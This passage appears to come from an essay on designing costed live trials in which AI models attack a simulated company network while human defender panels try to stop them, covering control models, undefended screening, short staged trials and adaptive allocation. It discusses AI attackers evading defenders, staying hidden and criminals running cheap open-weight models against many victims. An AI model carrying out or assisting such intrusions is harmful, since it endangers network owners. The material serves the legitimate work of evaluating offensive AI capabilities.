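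This reasoning assumes the model best at breaking in is also best at surviving a defence. Irregular's results give some reason to doubt that. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's average success rate on multi-stage attacks was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Yet, as noted earlier, the two models performed equally well on evasion.

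With only one attacker, the evaluator also can't tell a strong model from a weak panel. Ten wins out of ten could mean either.

Another bias is the neglect of cheap open-weight models. Evaluators must pay for the panel whichever model attacks, so a trial of the same length with DeepSeek V4-Pro as the attacker would still cost about $5,621. They therefore have little financial reason to choose a weaker model.

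A criminal could make 141 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the $1.19 a run that AISI calculated, for the $168 that one median run of GPT-6.2 Astra costs. If a model at that price got past defenders 2% of the time, each success would cost about $60 in tokens, provided that the attempts were against different victims who didn't warn one another. GPT-6.2 Astra would cost more per success even if it won every time.

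Live trials are an impractical way to establish that a model rarely succeeds. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 2%, a panel would have to beat it about 150 times in a row. That would cost roughly $843,000, compared with $179 for the tokens.

The 2% is invented, and DeepSeek V4-Pro may be far too weak to reach it. AISI found that DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, while GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. But open-weight models have been improving. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can autonomously carry out a full intrusion into a weakly defended company network. An evaluator that tests only the strongest model will have no results from defended trials of open-weight models, which criminals can get most easily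 and developers cannot withdraw.

### Keeping an older model as a control

Splitting the trials between a new model and an older one gives the evaluator a baseline. If the new model wins four times out of five and the old one never wins, the panel was evidently able to stop an AI attacker. The evaluator can also test the older model again the next year. If it does much better against a new panel, the new panel is probably weaker or the range has changed.

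The evaluator has to choose the older model carefully. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 Sol the control model on Zero Energy. Its failures were useful there because they showed that the range was hard for a recent model, but it would be almost useless in live trials on the same range. A model that fails when nobody is defending would lose to the panel even if the panel did nothing, and five such trials would cost about $28,900.

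A control for live trials should win nearly every undefended run. GPT-6 Astra did, but its median run took 42.6 hours. With support costs rising in proportion to time, each GPT-6 Astra trial would cost about $16,000. The $60,000 would then buy four trials of GPT-6.2 Astra and two of GPT-6 Astra, instead of five of each. A 16-hour limit would make five of each affordable again, but GPT-6 Astra would run out of time in most of its trials.

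An open-weight model could make a better control if it is strong enough to solve the range undefended, because, as AISI notes, providers can't change or retire it. Using one would also give the evaluator at least some defended results for open-weight models. There may not yet be an open-weight model strong enough for a range as hard as Zero Energy, so the evaluator might have to run the comparison on an easier range.

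Keeping the model the same isn't enough to make results from different years comparable. Zorz reports that Zero Energy's machines ran software patched only up to some point before September 2026. Researchers will keep publishing flaws in that software, and later models may learn about them in training. The unchanged range would then be easier for new models, but updating its software would change the test for the old model.

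### Screening models without defenders

Ten undefended runs of a model as cheap as GPT-6.2 Astra cost $1,680, less than a third of the cost of one live trial. Screening four such models this way would cost $6,720 and reduce the number of live trials from ten to nine. On Zero Energy, screening would have ruled out GPT-5.6 Sol, so the evaluator would not have needed any live trials of that model. The evaluator can do the screening runs in parallel, so they need only take a day or two of an access window.

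Deciding what counts as passing is harder. Mythos Preview won 3 of its 10 runs on The Last Ones and its newer checkpoint won 6, while AISI reported 3 out of 10 for GPT-5.5. All three would pass if one win were enough, but only the newer checkpoint would pass if a model had to win more than half of its runs.

A low bar makes the evaluator less likely to overlook a dangerous model, but it also makes the live results harder to interpret. A model that wins 30% of its undefended runs would lose all five live trials about 17% of the time even if the defenders did nothing. But if a model wins every undefended run, each loss in a live trial is good evidence that the defenders had an effect. An evaluator that mainly wants to measure the value of a defence should therefore set the bar high, and one that mainly wants early warning should set it low.

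Screening is biased against models that need a long time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the compute limit changes how capable a model appears and which tasks it can solve. Screening runs should therefore have a generous token limit, even if the live trials can't.

Screening without defenders also doesn't penalise noisy attackers. The evaluator could add a second filter by testing models against an AI defender before they face people. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders cut attackers' success rates from 41–100% to 0–55%, so this filter could remove many candidates. Some of them might have beaten a human panel, though, so a model that loses to the AI defender should still get an occasional live trial.

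### Several short trials instead of a long one

Much of the expense comes from the length of the attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark for AI attackers, separates breaking in through a website from moving between machines inside the network, and gives each task at most two hours. An evaluator could also split up the attack for a live panel by giving the attacker a foothold, such as a working stolen password, and running only the next stage.

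A four-hour trial would cost $1,200 for three defenders and $44 for tokens. Assuming $500 for support, which allows for resets not getting cheaper, the total would be $1,744 and the budget would buy 34 trials. Two trials would fit into an eight-hour shift, so the panel wouldn't have to work at night.

However, the goal would have to be much smaller. Even though the router fault on Zero Energy effectively gave the models a foothold, the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. In a four-hour trial with the same goal, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero even with no defenders. The evaluator would need an intermediate goal, such as taking over one server, and should check in undefended runs that the model can usually reach it in time.

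Short trials are biased in both directions. A planted password leaves no failed logins or scans for defenders to find, so the model starts with an advantage it might not have gained on its own. A tight limit favours the panel, especially against the newest models. AISI notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token limits, so short trials would probably understate the gap between a new model and its predecessor.

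Short trials are good for finding out which stage the defenders handle badly, but an evaluator that wants an overall success rate still needs some full-length attacks. Multiplying the results for each stage would give the overall rate only if the stages were independent. In that case, a model that got through each of three stages 60% of the time would complete the attack about 22% of the time. But the stages wouldn't be independent, because defenders who have just caught an intruder in the first stage will be looking for it in the second, and a model that got in silently will have an easier time later.

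### Moving trials as results come in

The evaluator doesn't have to fix the whole division beforehand. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that stops testing a model on a task once the estimate of its performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97%. If a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the tool requires extra data, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

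Savings on that scale won't happen with ten live trials, which are too few to produce a precise estimate. Contractors may also expect payment for shifts that the evaluator cancels. But the idea still applies, since the evaluator can move trials from one model to another without changing the panel's rota.

Suppose two models have passed the screening, both are about as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra, and the evaluator can afford nine trials. It could start with three trials of each model. If one model wins all three and the other wins one, the evaluator would learn more by spending the last three trials on the second. If neither wins any, it might spend them on the model that came closest, perhaps with an instruction to stay hidden. The evaluator should write these rules down before the first attack, because after six trials almost any pattern can seem to justify more tests of the more exciting model.
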